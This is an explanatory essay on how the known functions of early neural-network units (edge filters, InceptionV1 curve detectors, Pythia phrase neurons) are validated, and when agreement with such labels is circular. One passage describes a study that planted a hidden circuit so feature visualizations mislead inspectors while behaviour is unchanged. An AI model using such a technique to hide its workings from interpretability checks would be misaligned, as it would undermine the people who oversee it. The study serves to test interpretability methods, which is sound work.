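# How independent is the known function of early-layer features in neural networks?

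## What does it mean to say that an early unit's function is known?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network do and how they work together to produce its outputs. Nobody designs these parts. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, so researchers have to work out afterward what the network computes. They have invented many methods for this, and to check a method they need cases where they already know the right answer.

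Researchers often use parts near a network's input as test cases with known answers. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) proposed a new way to break a network's activity into components. They tried it on a group of units in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of curved lines. They chose this case because they considered its answer "known in advance". What "known" means here depends on what a unit is, how researchers study one, and which of several different things they have found out about it.

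### Layers, weights and units

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before and outputs new ones, called activations. To produce an activation, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Image networks do much of this with convolutional filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image, computing the same weighted sum at every position. A unit is a single neuron or a single convolutional channel, which outputs one number per position. A unit "fires" when its output is high.

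A simple 3×3 filter might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, and run over a greyscale image in which 0 is black and 1 is white. The weighted sum of the pixels is 0 on an evenly lit patch, 3 on a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, and −3 on the mirror image. The nonlinear function turns the −3 into 0, so the filter responds to a vertical edge only when the dark side is on the left. Real first-layer filters are larger, cover three colour channels and have smoother weights, but many also have alternating stripes of positive and negative weight, which fade towards the rim. These are called Gabor filters. In *Zoom In*, an essay that argued for reading algorithms directly off a network's weights, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat it as widely accepted that the first layer of vision models trained on natural images will learn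 such filters.

Most language models are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and contain the neurons. A neuron's activation is σ(w·h + b), where h is the normalized residual stream at that position, w holds the neuron's input weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps negative inputs to roughly zero.

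Tokens don't always match units of meaning. "Social security" takes up two tokens, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, note that "Harvard" without a space before it splits into "Har" and "vard". They searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons that fire on the second token of a phrase, such as "security" right after "social", but not when either word appears without the other. Such a neuron needs information from both positions, so an attention layer must first carry information about "social" to the position of "security". The neuron therefore can't be in Pythia's first layer, where a neuron's activation depends only on the current token. Researchers call the early joining of tokens into words and phrases detokenization.

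### How researchers study a unit

Feature visualization starts from a more or less random image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. The final image shows something that strongly activates the unit, but not everything that does.

Researchers collect top-activating examples by running a large dataset through the network and keeping the items that activate the unit most strongly. They then look for what those items have in common, so the result depends on the dataset and the person looking.

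A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a word is a verb. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to approximate each activation vector x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Here b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are learned directions, and only a few of the strengths fᵢ(x) are above zero for any one input. Researchers interpret the directions instead of the neurons, hoping each direction stands for one thing.

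In an ablation, researchers fix a unit's output at zero or some other constant and run the network again. The change in the network's predictions indicates how much the later layers depend on the unit. None of the other four methods measures this dependence.

### Three claims inside one label

A reference label is an accepted description of a unit's function that researchers treat as the right answer in a test. "Edge detector" is one, and "social security neuron" could be another. Labels this short tend to combine three claims that need different evidence.

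The response claim covers which inputs make the unit fire and which do not, and the second part is easy to forget. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone who sees only the pictures that fire the neuron would think "animal" describes it perfectly, but the neuron doesn't fire on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. "Dog" is too narrow because it leaves out the cat. A common way to check a description is to show people the top-activating examples and ask whether it fits, but the paper shows that this cannot catch a description that is too broad. When Oikarinen and colleagues added random false positives to correct labels on real neurons until each label covered twice as many inputs, the score did not fall noticeably for any neuron.

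The computation claim concerns how the weights produce the response, and the use claim concerns what the rest of the network does with the unit's output. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish what causes a component to activate from what follows when it does, and they would prefer descriptions that cover both. The computation claim is separate from the response claim because researchers can map a unit's responses without looking at its weights. The three claims also receive unequal attention. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that InceptionV1's curve detectors really detect curves, and by this sorting four concern response, two computation and one use.

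The computation claim about the toy edge filter is about as secure as such a claim can be, because the inputs are pixels and the nine weights are the whole mechanism. The response claim can still be false. Suppose brightness rises smoothly across the patch, from 0.4 in the left column through 0.5 to 0.6 in the right. The filter returns 0.6, exactly what it returns for a sharp but faint boundary between 0.4 and 0.6. It fires when the right column is brighter than the left, whether or not there is an edge. People who talk about edge detectors usually mean something closer to "fires on edges and on nothing else", which is false of this filter.

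Neither wording describes how later layers use the filter. The filter's own nine weights would be the same whether the next layer combined it with others into a unit that fires on outlines, combined it into one that fires on fur, or gave it weights so close to zero that it hardly mattered.

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fire on the phrase "social security" and mostly stay quiet on word pairs containing only one of its two words. In a wider sample of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". Researchers call such units polysemantic. Although no single neuron's response is specific to the phrase, the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the sample. A "feature" therefore needs to be distinguished from a "unit". A feature is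 a property of the input that the network represents, and here three units represent it together.

The claims about computation and use are still mostly open. A list of phrases that activate the neuron does not show how attention moved information about "social" to the right position, or whether later layers add up the three activations as the researchers did. The clean separation makes it reasonable to guess that they do, but testing this requires an experiment on the later layers.

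Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on another sort of neuron, which fires on French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, fixing a single such neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French sequences by 8% on average. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the increase was 0.2%. Someone looking only at responses would have called both "the French neuron", so the label gives little idea of how much depends on the neuron. The larger model has roughly 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so other neurons may well carry much of the same information. If they do, the small effect would not mean that the network doesn't use the neuron.

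### Why early features became the reference

Early units are appealing to study partly because they are close to the input. A first-layer filter computes one weighted sum of the pixels, and even a few layers later the chain of computation is short enough to trace. The relevant inputs are also easy to make, since a researcher can draw an edge at any angle and contrast but can't draw every possible dog.

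Having words for early features makes them look simple, but is weaker evidence than it seems that we know their function. Easily described units such as edge filters may not be typical of early layers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes a neuron in the network's second layer that earlier researchers had been unable to categorize. A sparse autoencoder split its activity into brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. In language models, early layers may even be harder to interpret than later ones. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from weight statistics and results on toy models that the first quarter of the MLP layers packs many features into shared neurons considerably more than the remaining layers do.

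Further evidence comes from units that recur across networks. Olah and colleagues report finding both curve detectors and units that fire where a finely detailed region meets a smooth one in four image classifiers with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). They call this evidence anecdotal. They also warn that units in two networks can be highly correlated and still differ in an important way, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would. Recurrence suggests that a unit is not an accident of one training run. It is much weaker evidence that the unit's label is correct, because researchers who misdescribe a unit in one network can misdescribe its counterpart in another.

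Still, the early units of InceptionV1 are the obvious place to try a new tool. Gorton calls the curve detectors likely the best characterized neurons in the network, and cites the existing literature on them as the reason for studying sparse autoencoders there.

Unlike early units, each final-layer unit in an image classifier corresponds to a category chosen by the people who built the training set. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on these units to test methods for describing neurons. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024), which describes a method for naming neurons automatically, measures accuracy on the first 100 final-layer neurons of the classifier ResNet50, on the grounds that most neurons have no ground-truth concept. The method produced an interpretation for 99 of the 100, against 11 for an older method. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known concepts, such as those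 in the final layer, to rank different ways of scoring a description. They scored every pairing of neuron and description and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88 and rank correlation only 0.09. This comparison was possible only because the correct concepts were known independently of the scoring methods.

Training labels determine only how an output unit is used. People read its activation as the network's score for a category, but the activation tracks that category only as well as the classifier's accuracy allows. Even so, people know what the unit is for without having to interpret it. The same is true of networks whose weights people write by hand, which Sharkey and colleagues list as another source of ground truth.

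An edge filter or a phrase neuron in a trained network has no such assignment. Somebody had to examine it and decide what it does, often with the methods described above. Olah and colleagues began their case for curve detectors with feature visualization and dataset examples. Gorton later relied mainly on the same two methods, supplemented by synthetic curves, to interpret sparse autoencoder directions in the same network. Sharkey and colleagues observe that many researchers validate a description by applying a different description method. But two methods that share a dataset or an assumption can make the same mistake, and in that case a new method's agreement with the accepted label shows only that it resembles the old ones. How independent are the labels of early units from the methods that researchers test on them?

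## When is agreement with known features circular, and what is it worth?

To judge a test against a reference label, we need to ask whether the label would contain the same mistake if the tested method were wrong about the unit. If it would, the method and the label would agree whether or not either was right.

Circular validation means testing a method against labels that depend on the method itself or on an assumption the method also makes. Validation can be more or less circular, and a test can mislead even when all its labels are correct.

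### What a label can depend on

Agreement with a known feature is most plainly circular when the tool being tested also produced the label. Suppose someone runs feature visualization on a unit, sees a boundary between light and dark, and labels the unit "vertical edge". Citing that unit later as evidence that feature visualization works can show only that the procedure gives the same result twice.

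More often, a related method produced the label. For example, a person may have written it after looking at the photographs that most activate the unit, and the new tool may be a language model that describes the same photographs. The language model might describe them differently, so agreement is some evidence for the label. But if the dataset contains very few smooth brightness gradients, the person and the language model will both miss that the unit responds to gradients as well as edges.

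The label can also be independent when the choice of unit is not. A researcher can draw edges at many angles and contrasts, add gradients and textures as controls, and measure the unit's response to each. The angle of each edge is known from the drawing, so it doesn't depend on any interpretability method. But if the researcher chose the unit from hundreds because its visualization looked like an edge, units with confusing visualizations were never tested.

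To make both the label and the selection independent, researchers could take every unit in a layer, or a random sample, and measure each one's response to inputs whose properties they defined in advance. They would include units that fit no simple description. They could also build a network whose workings are known from the start. Sharkey and colleagues describe doing this by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, or by training an ordinary network while forcing its internal parts to follow a predetermined explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly uses constructed binary images, tabular data and time series to test methods that explain a model's behavior. But constructed networks may not resemble trained ones, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on small toy models can encourage methods that fail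 to generalize to more realistic settings.

One label can fall under several of these descriptions because it combines claims about a unit's response, computation and use. For example, researchers may have measured the unit's response with drawn stimuli but guessed its use from a picture. A test against that label would be fair for the response claim but possibly circular for the use claim.

### Does it matter where a hypothesis came from?

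A good reply to worries about circularity is that a hypothesis can come from anywhere, including a visualization or a hunch, as long as someone later ran a test that could have refuted it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes falsifiability in this sense one of three standards for interpretability claims, along with reproducibility and predictive power. On this view, it is not a problem that feature visualization first suggested InceptionV1's curve detectors, provided that later experiments with drawn curves could have refuted that hypothesis.

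For the truth of a single label, I find no fault in this reply, so long as the later test really could have failed.

 

Lee and colleagues give an example of a test that seems able to fail but can't. In a translation model's training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron fires on these sentences and makes the model choose the masculine form. It could be a "doctor" neuron or a "male" neuron, and every further sentence from the same data will fit both labels. Only a sentence about a female doctor, or about a man in another job, can distinguish them. A serious test therefore needs inputs on which rival labels lead to different predictions, and the original dataset may not contain any.

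Confirming the labels with later experiments doesn't correct for selection in which units were labelled. In a hypothetical layer of 100 units, 30 respond to one simple pattern and 70 to several unrelated things. Feature visualization makes only the simple units legible, so researchers label those 30, and later experiments confirm every label. Method A then describes 27 of the 30 simple units correctly and 14 of the other 70, while Method B describes 24 and 35 correctly. A is therefore more accurate than B on the labelled units (90% to 80%) but less accurate across the whole layer (41% to 59%).

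The mistake is to extrapolate from 30 units to 100, and only a test on the other 70 can expose it. Trying to refute the labels would not have caught it, because the labels are all true. Such a reference set leaves out units like Gorton's second-layer neuron, which earlier researchers had been unable to categorize. There is also some evidence that interpretability researchers choose favorable cases more generally. Sharkey and colleagues report that evaluations on tasks that weren't cherry-picked remain relatively uncommon, and they worry that this favors methods that do well only in best-case scenarios and on simple tasks.

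### What medicine knows about this problem

Medical researchers evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing it with a reference standard, the procedure that determines who really has the condition. When the result of the test forms part of the reference standard, the error is called incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand x-ray can predict that a broken finger will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the patient had surgery. But surgeons look at the x-ray when they decide whether to operate, so the x-ray partly determines the outcome it is supposed to predict and appears more accurate than it is.

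An obvious remedy is to hide the test result from whoever sets the reference standard. But *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, points out that experts who can't see the scans may get the diagnosis wrong. Interpretability researchers who label units without looking at visualizations would face the same trade-off.

Hiding the result also doesn't help when both sides rely on the same information. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was an expert's reading of the same image that the AI system received. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no sign that the experts had seen the system's output, so this was not incorporation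 bias in the strict sense. But if a lesion doesn't show up on the image, the expert and the system will both miss it. They call these correlated errors, and the only solution they see is a reference based on information that the system did not use.

The error can be large. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital radiograph revealed only 27% of the disease that tissue samples confirmed. A system that flags 90% of the cases an expert flags and 2% of everything else, with no other access to the disease, would find about 26% of real cases (0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73), although a study that used the expert's labels would report 90%. Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario, not a correction, because a real system might notice signs that experts overlook. They also found one family of commercial systems that had scored 92.3% against readings of the same images and 47.9% against separate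 3D scans. The two scores came from studies that also differed in patients and design, so the choice of reference may explain only part of the gap.

A unit's top-activating photographs play the same role as the radiograph. Two people who label the unit from these photographs without consulting each other will both miss whatever the photographs leave out.

The selection of test cases can also distort results in medicine. In one study the review covers, an AI system found 33.6% of lesions smaller than a millimetre and at least 80% of those between one and five millimetres. A test set of large lesions would overstate how well this system detects lesions in general, even if every label were correct.

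### When the yardstick is another method

Interpretability has a well-documented version of this problem in work on attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input, such as a word, contributed to a model's prediction. Researchers often check these scores by modifying the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the prediction changes. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that this check is itself an attribution method. If it deletes one word at a time, it is identical to leave-one-out, a basic method that scores each word by how much the prediction changes when that word is deleted. The check therefore measures how similar two methods are, not whether either is faithful to the model.

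To demonstrate this, they compared three attribution methods on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Besides leave-one-out, they used Marg, which considers the words that could plausibly replace the target word, and HEDGE, which replaces the surrounding words with blank padding. They kept the same basic measure and changed how the check modified the text. Higher scores are better:

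| Attribution method | Check deletes important words | Check replaces important words | Check pads unimportant words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the check that most resembles it. HEDGE came last under both deletion and replacement, but did better on a check that Ju and colleagues designed to suit it. The scores have some meaning, because the classifier's predictions do change in all of these checks. But someone could have produced the winner they wanted by choosing which modification to use.

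Ju and colleagues also object to using human explanations as ground truth, and their example shows that a standard can be independent of every attribution method and still be wrong. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they deleted the questions, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. A person explaining the right answer would surely refer to the question, but a faithful explanation of this model often shouldn't. Similarly, a researcher's idea of an edge can be independent of every interpretability tool and still fail to match what a filter does.

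### How much a second method adds

A high rate of agreement between two methods can be misleading because they may share errors. If each method is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no labels and their errors are independent, both will be right on about 64 labels (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on about 68. If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on all 100.

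Perfect agreement is weaker evidence here than partial agreement. When the independent methods agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68), while the methods with identical errors are right 80% of the time, no better than one method alone. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the methods' errors are independent. This is a little easier to tell with free-text descriptions than with yes-or-no labels. A description can be wrong in many ways, so two methods that give the same incorrect one probably have something in common.

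Suppose a unit has a 0.5 probability of being an edge detector before anyone examines it. A method outputs "edge" with probability 0.9 if the unit is an edge detector and 0.2 if it isn't. One "edge" output multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the probability to 0.82. If a second, independent and equally accurate method also outputs "edge", the odds rise by another factor of 4.5 and the probability reaches 0.95. If the second method copies the first, the probability stays at 0.82.

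Now suppose the second method copies the first method's output half the time and works independently otherwise. If the first output was "edge", the second matches it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 when the unit is an edge detector and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 when it isn't. A match then multiplies the odds that the unit is an edge detector by only 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and raises the probability to 0.88.

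So a method that copies half the time provides much less than half the evidence of an independent one. If several such methods each had a separate 50% chance of copying the first, it would take four to provide more evidence than one independent method. A long list of agreeing methods may add little evidence if they overlap heavily.

These numbers are invented, and the fixed rate of copying is a simplification. Real methods share datasets, assumptions and habits of interpretation, so their errors coincide for some kinds of units and not for others. Two documented failures give a better idea of which errors spread between methods.

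### Meanings that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much top-activating examples in BERT, a 2018 language model, depend on the dataset. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a given neuron in the final layer, they looked at the ten sentences from one source that activated it most.

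In the Quora data, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these datasets could have persuaded a careful researcher that the neuron had a clear meaning.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%), compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%), so they were not just imagining the patterns. But both also found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for random directions in the model's activation space (82%). Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the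 four sources.

The samples are small, but a pattern was about as likely for a random direction as for a neuron, so by the calculation above, finding one barely changes the odds that the neuron is a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations: the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, similar sentences cluster together within each region, and annotators sometimes make mistakes. The first two would produce a coherent list of top sentences for almost any direction, and a different list for each dataset.

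Other methods that rely on the same text can repeat this error. A language model asked to describe the top-activating sentences would be given the same misleading list, and a probe or sparse autoencoder would be trained on the same narrow sample of text. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "refusal" feature in chat-formatted text, but the feature failed to generalize to ordinary web text. A derivation from the weights would avoid this problem because it doesn't sample text.

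It is less clear how far the result extends to early layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe the illusion occurs there too, but they base this on an informal look at layers 2 and 7. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less vulnerable, because each promotes one particular next token and so should behave consistently in any context, and because the data come from The Pile, a collection of many smaller, varied datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Varied data make this error less likely, but researchers can only check the kinds of text they included.

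### Pictures that do not match behavior

Feature visualization avoids that error because it doesn't search a dataset, but it has a different one. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified InceptionV1 so that its visualizations were unrelated to its behavior on photographs.

They did this by adding a small circuit to the network. The circuit contains a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during feature visualization. It passes on the activation of, say, the unit for feathers when the input is a photograph, and that of the unit for donuts when the input is artificial. A researcher who visualizes the circuit's output will therefore see donuts, even though the output responds to feathers, not donuts, in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to shuffle the visualizations of the whole final layer, and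 the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a different network, ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one middle layer produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like this, and Geirhos and colleagues treat it as a proof of concept, so they also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualized each output unit, fed the visualization back into the network, and compared its activations with those for real photographs of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category scored 1 and photographs of different categories scored 0. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means that the activations for a visualization of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph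 of an airplane would be.

This result is weaker evidence about early units than it may appear, because the pictures were visualizations of output units, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in its low-level features. Their mathematical argument applies more broadly. A visualization approximates the input that activates a unit most, and knowing where a function peaks usually reveals little about its other values. They prove that knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and both activation values, isn't enough in general to predict whether another input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks as a class, and even for a weighted sum of two or more inputs.

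The toy edge filter shows how this can happen. Its output peaks at 3, on a patch that is black on the left and white on the right. If the three weights on the right change from 1, 1 and 1 to 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same patch still produces the highest output, which is still 3. But the new filter depends mostly on one pixel. When that pixel is white and the rest of the patch is black, the original filter returns 1 and the new one returns 2.8. This difference is obvious from the weights but doesn't appear in the visualizations.

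Top-activating photographs would have exposed the donut circuit, because the circuit leaves the response to photographs intact. This is a good reason to use them alongside feature visualization, as Olah and colleagues did for the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend the combination, although they note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate dataset examples too. They advise using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it.

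The two methods still share a weakness, because both focus on a unit's strongest activations. If a unit responds to curves when it fires strongly and to several other things when it fires moderately, both methods could support the label "curve detector". Their agreement would be some evidence that the label isn't due to a dataset artifact or a misleading picture, but no evidence about what the unit responds to when it fires moderately.

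### Recent checks on neuron explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues used two checks to test 18 scores that researchers use to judge descriptions of neurons. One check makes a correct label too broad by adding random inputs to it, and the other makes it too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs it covers. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

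The correlation results show how easily a shared weakness can return. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly, correlation fell for over 99% of neurons in both checks. They then drew half of the inputs from those that activated each neuron most strongly, as earlier evaluations of language-model neurons had done. Correlation now fell for only 60% of neurons when the label was too broad, because the new sample reintroduced the bias of top-activating examples even though the formula was the same.

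Most of the failures involve units that rarely fire. In simulations with units that fired on more than 10% of inputs, nearly every score could detect a label that was too broad. For units that fired less often, many scores barely changed. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, because their training encourages each direction to be active rarely.

Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend evaluating a description on different data from those that produced it. This is sensible, but the new data need to be of a different kind. If Bolukbasi and colleagues had split the Quora questions in half, neuron 221 would probably have looked like a song-meaning neuron in both halves. In the two checks, researchers also assume that the reference labels are correct, so the checks can reveal a bad score but not a bad label.

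Some researchers now use language models as agents that investigate a network and explain its parts, and they evaluate these agents by comparing their explanations with those of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out that the expert explanations can be incomplete or subjective, that the comparison ignores how the agent reached its answer, and that the language model may have memorized the published explanation or made an informed guess.

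A language-model agent may well have read about InceptionV1's curve detectors during training, in which case it could copy their label directly from memory without learning anything from its experiments. This risk is probably highest for the best-known reference units, which makes them a poor test for such agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes checking instead whether components that an agent groups together are functionally interchangeable in the model, which requires no expert explanations. The paper calls this a proof of concept and acknowledges that it doesn't solve every problem. The check can test whether two units belong together, but both could still have the same wrong label.

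## What can the weights alone establish about an edge detector?

A researcher can avoid relying on another interpretability method by working out a unit's behavior from the network's parameters, without first sampling its activations. This weight-level verification is easiest in the first layer of an image network, because the inputs are pixels, whose values we can understand without an interpretability method.

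### A filter worked by hand

Before the nonlinearity, a first-layer unit's response to a patch of pixels x is z = w·x + b, where w is the weights and b is a constant called the bias. The toy edge filter has three rows of (−1, 0, 1) and a bias of zero. So for any patch, the response is the sum of the right column of pixels minus the sum of the left column.

| Patch | Brightness of left, middle and right columns | Response |
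| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly lit | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Dark-to-bright boundary | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Bright-to-dark boundary | 1, 0, 0 | −3 |
| Smooth ramp | 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 |
| Thin bright line | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the response to every patch, so we could learn nothing more about the response from an experiment. But the formula doesn't show that "edge" describes the filter better than other words would. The ramp again produces the same response as the boundary, and the thin line produces none, even though it has a boundary on each side. The middle column has no effect, so a patch with a black left column and a white right column scores 3 even if the pixels between them are random noise.

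"Brightness slope" would be a more accurate label. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) uses a difference operator with the row (−1/2, 0, 1/2), which approximates how fast brightness changes from left to right. Each row of the toy filter is twice this operator, so the filter's response is six times the average slope across its three rows. On the ramp, brightness rises by 0.5 per pixel, so the response is 6 × 0.5 = 3.

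The bias and the nonlinearity don't justify calling the filter an edge detector either. The boundary and the ramp both produce 3 before the bias is added, so no threshold can separate them. With a bias of −2, for example, the filter would not respond to faint changes in brightness, but the boundary and the ramp would both still produce 3 − 2 = 1.

The network can still distinguish a sharp edge from a ramp, because it applies the filter at every position. As the filter slides across a sharp boundary between two even regions, it gives 0, 3, 3, 0. Across a ramp that passes through one intermediate grey, it gives 1.5, 3, 1.5. A later unit could use this difference to separate edges from ramps, and the name "edge detector" would fit that unit better than it fits the filter.

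The weights of a real first-layer filter determine its response just as exactly, although the formula is harder to summarize because a 7×7 filter covering three colour channels has 147 weights. A Gabor filter, which has alternating stripes, responds to edges, bars and repeating gratings. Researchers can agree on all of its responses and still disagree about which of these patterns to name it after.

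### Checking feature visualization against a provable answer

For a first-layer unit, we can use algebra to find the input that activates it most, and check whether feature visualization produces the same one.

The search needs a limit on the input, because doubling a patch's contrast doubles the weighted sum. A convenient choice is to limit the patch's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, with brightness measured from mid-grey so that darker pixels are negative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·x ≤ ‖w‖‖x‖, where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the filter and the patch. The two sides are equal only when x is a positive multiple of w, so the patch of length 1 with the highest response is the filter divided by its length. Six of the toy filter's weights are 1 or −1 and the rest are zero, so its length is √6, or about 2.45, which is also the highest possible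 response to a patch of length 1.

Measured from mid-grey, the smooth ramp's columns are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, exactly half the filter's weights. Scaled to length 1, the ramp therefore produces the strongest response of any input of that length. A sharp boundary of the same length produces a response of only 2, so by this standard the toy edge detector responds more strongly to a blurred edge than to a crisp one.

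Feature visualization should recover the filter w. At each step, the search changes the pixels in the direction that raises the response fastest, and for a weighted sum that direction is always w. If the search starts from a random patch x₀ and takes t steps of size η, it reaches x₀ + tηw. As t grows, the random start matters less and the picture looks more like the filter.

This makes the first layer a good place to calibrate the method without circularity. A researcher could visualize every first-layer unit and measure how closely each picture matches the unit's weights. The weights would provide the right answers, so no one would have to judge what a picture shows. The test could also include units that are hard to describe, since a messy filter has a best input just as definite as a clean filter's.

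The calibration can also show how the choice of limit changes the picture. Suppose the researcher restricts each pixel to between 0 and 1 instead of limiting the length of the whole patch. The best patch is then black wherever the weight is negative and white wherever it is positive, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. This is why the altered filter in the previous section, with 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in its right column, had the same best patch as the original. With a limit on length, its best patch would be mostly one bright pixel. Restricting individual pixels also leaves the toy filter's middle column undetermined, because the weights there are zero and the search never changes those pixels. Two runs from different random starts would therefore produce different pictures, both optimal.

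Researchers usually add further constraints to keep the pictures from looking like noise. A common one is to shift the image slightly at each step. If the toy filter's image moves one pixel left, one pixel right or not at all, with equal probability, the search averages the three positions and each row of the picture tends towards a multiple of (−1, −1, 0, 1, 1). The picture is then five pixels wide, while the filter is only three. Someone who had only the picture would overestimate the region to which the unit responds, an error we can measure exactly in the first layer.

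Success in this test would show that a particular search procedure recovers weighted sums. It would be much weaker evidence that the procedure works on a unit ten layers up, whose response isn't a weighted sum of pixels. We can also run this test only where we don't need feature visualization, since anyone who can check a first-layer picture against the weights could have just looked at the weights.

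### Why the weights get harder to read with depth

A second-layer unit receives the outputs of first-layer units after the nonlinear function has replaced negative values with zero. Suppose it adds the outputs of the toy edge filter and its mirror image, which has the same weights with the signs reversed. If z is the toy filter's value before the nonlinear function, the sum is max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|, because at most one of the two terms is nonzero. The unit therefore outputs 3 on a vertical boundary whichever side is dark. This is a simple case of a common pattern in image networks, in which a second-layer unit fires on an edge of either polarity.

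Two inputs of length 1 activate this unit most strongly, the filter and its negative, so no single filter describes it. Feature visualization will produce one or the other depending on the random start. We can still write down the unit's exact function because only two first-layer units feed into it. With 64 units, each on or off, there could be up to 2⁶⁴ combinations (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), each with its own weighted sum of pixels.

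Other operations complicate the analysis further. Pooling often keeps only the largest response in a small neighborhood and discards its exact position. Some kinds of normalization divide a unit's output by a measure of how active other units are, so the output also depends on units it isn't directly connected to.

The weights determine the network's behavior as completely at layer 20 as at layer 1, but the description of that behavior becomes too long for a person to use as depth increases. Researchers therefore work one layer at a time, because a weight of 0.8 from unit A to unit B means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what unit A does. They describe the first-layer units from their weights on pixels, then each second-layer unit from its weights on first-layer units, and continue upward.

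This chain of inference has a secure starting point, but each label in it simplifies an exact function. Labeling the toy filter "vertical edge" leaves out its response to ramps. If a second-layer unit adds up many such filters, the natural label for it is "edges in several positions", although it will also fire on smooth shading. This mistake could lead someone to overlook a unit like Gorton's second-layer neuron, which responded partly to brightness gradients.

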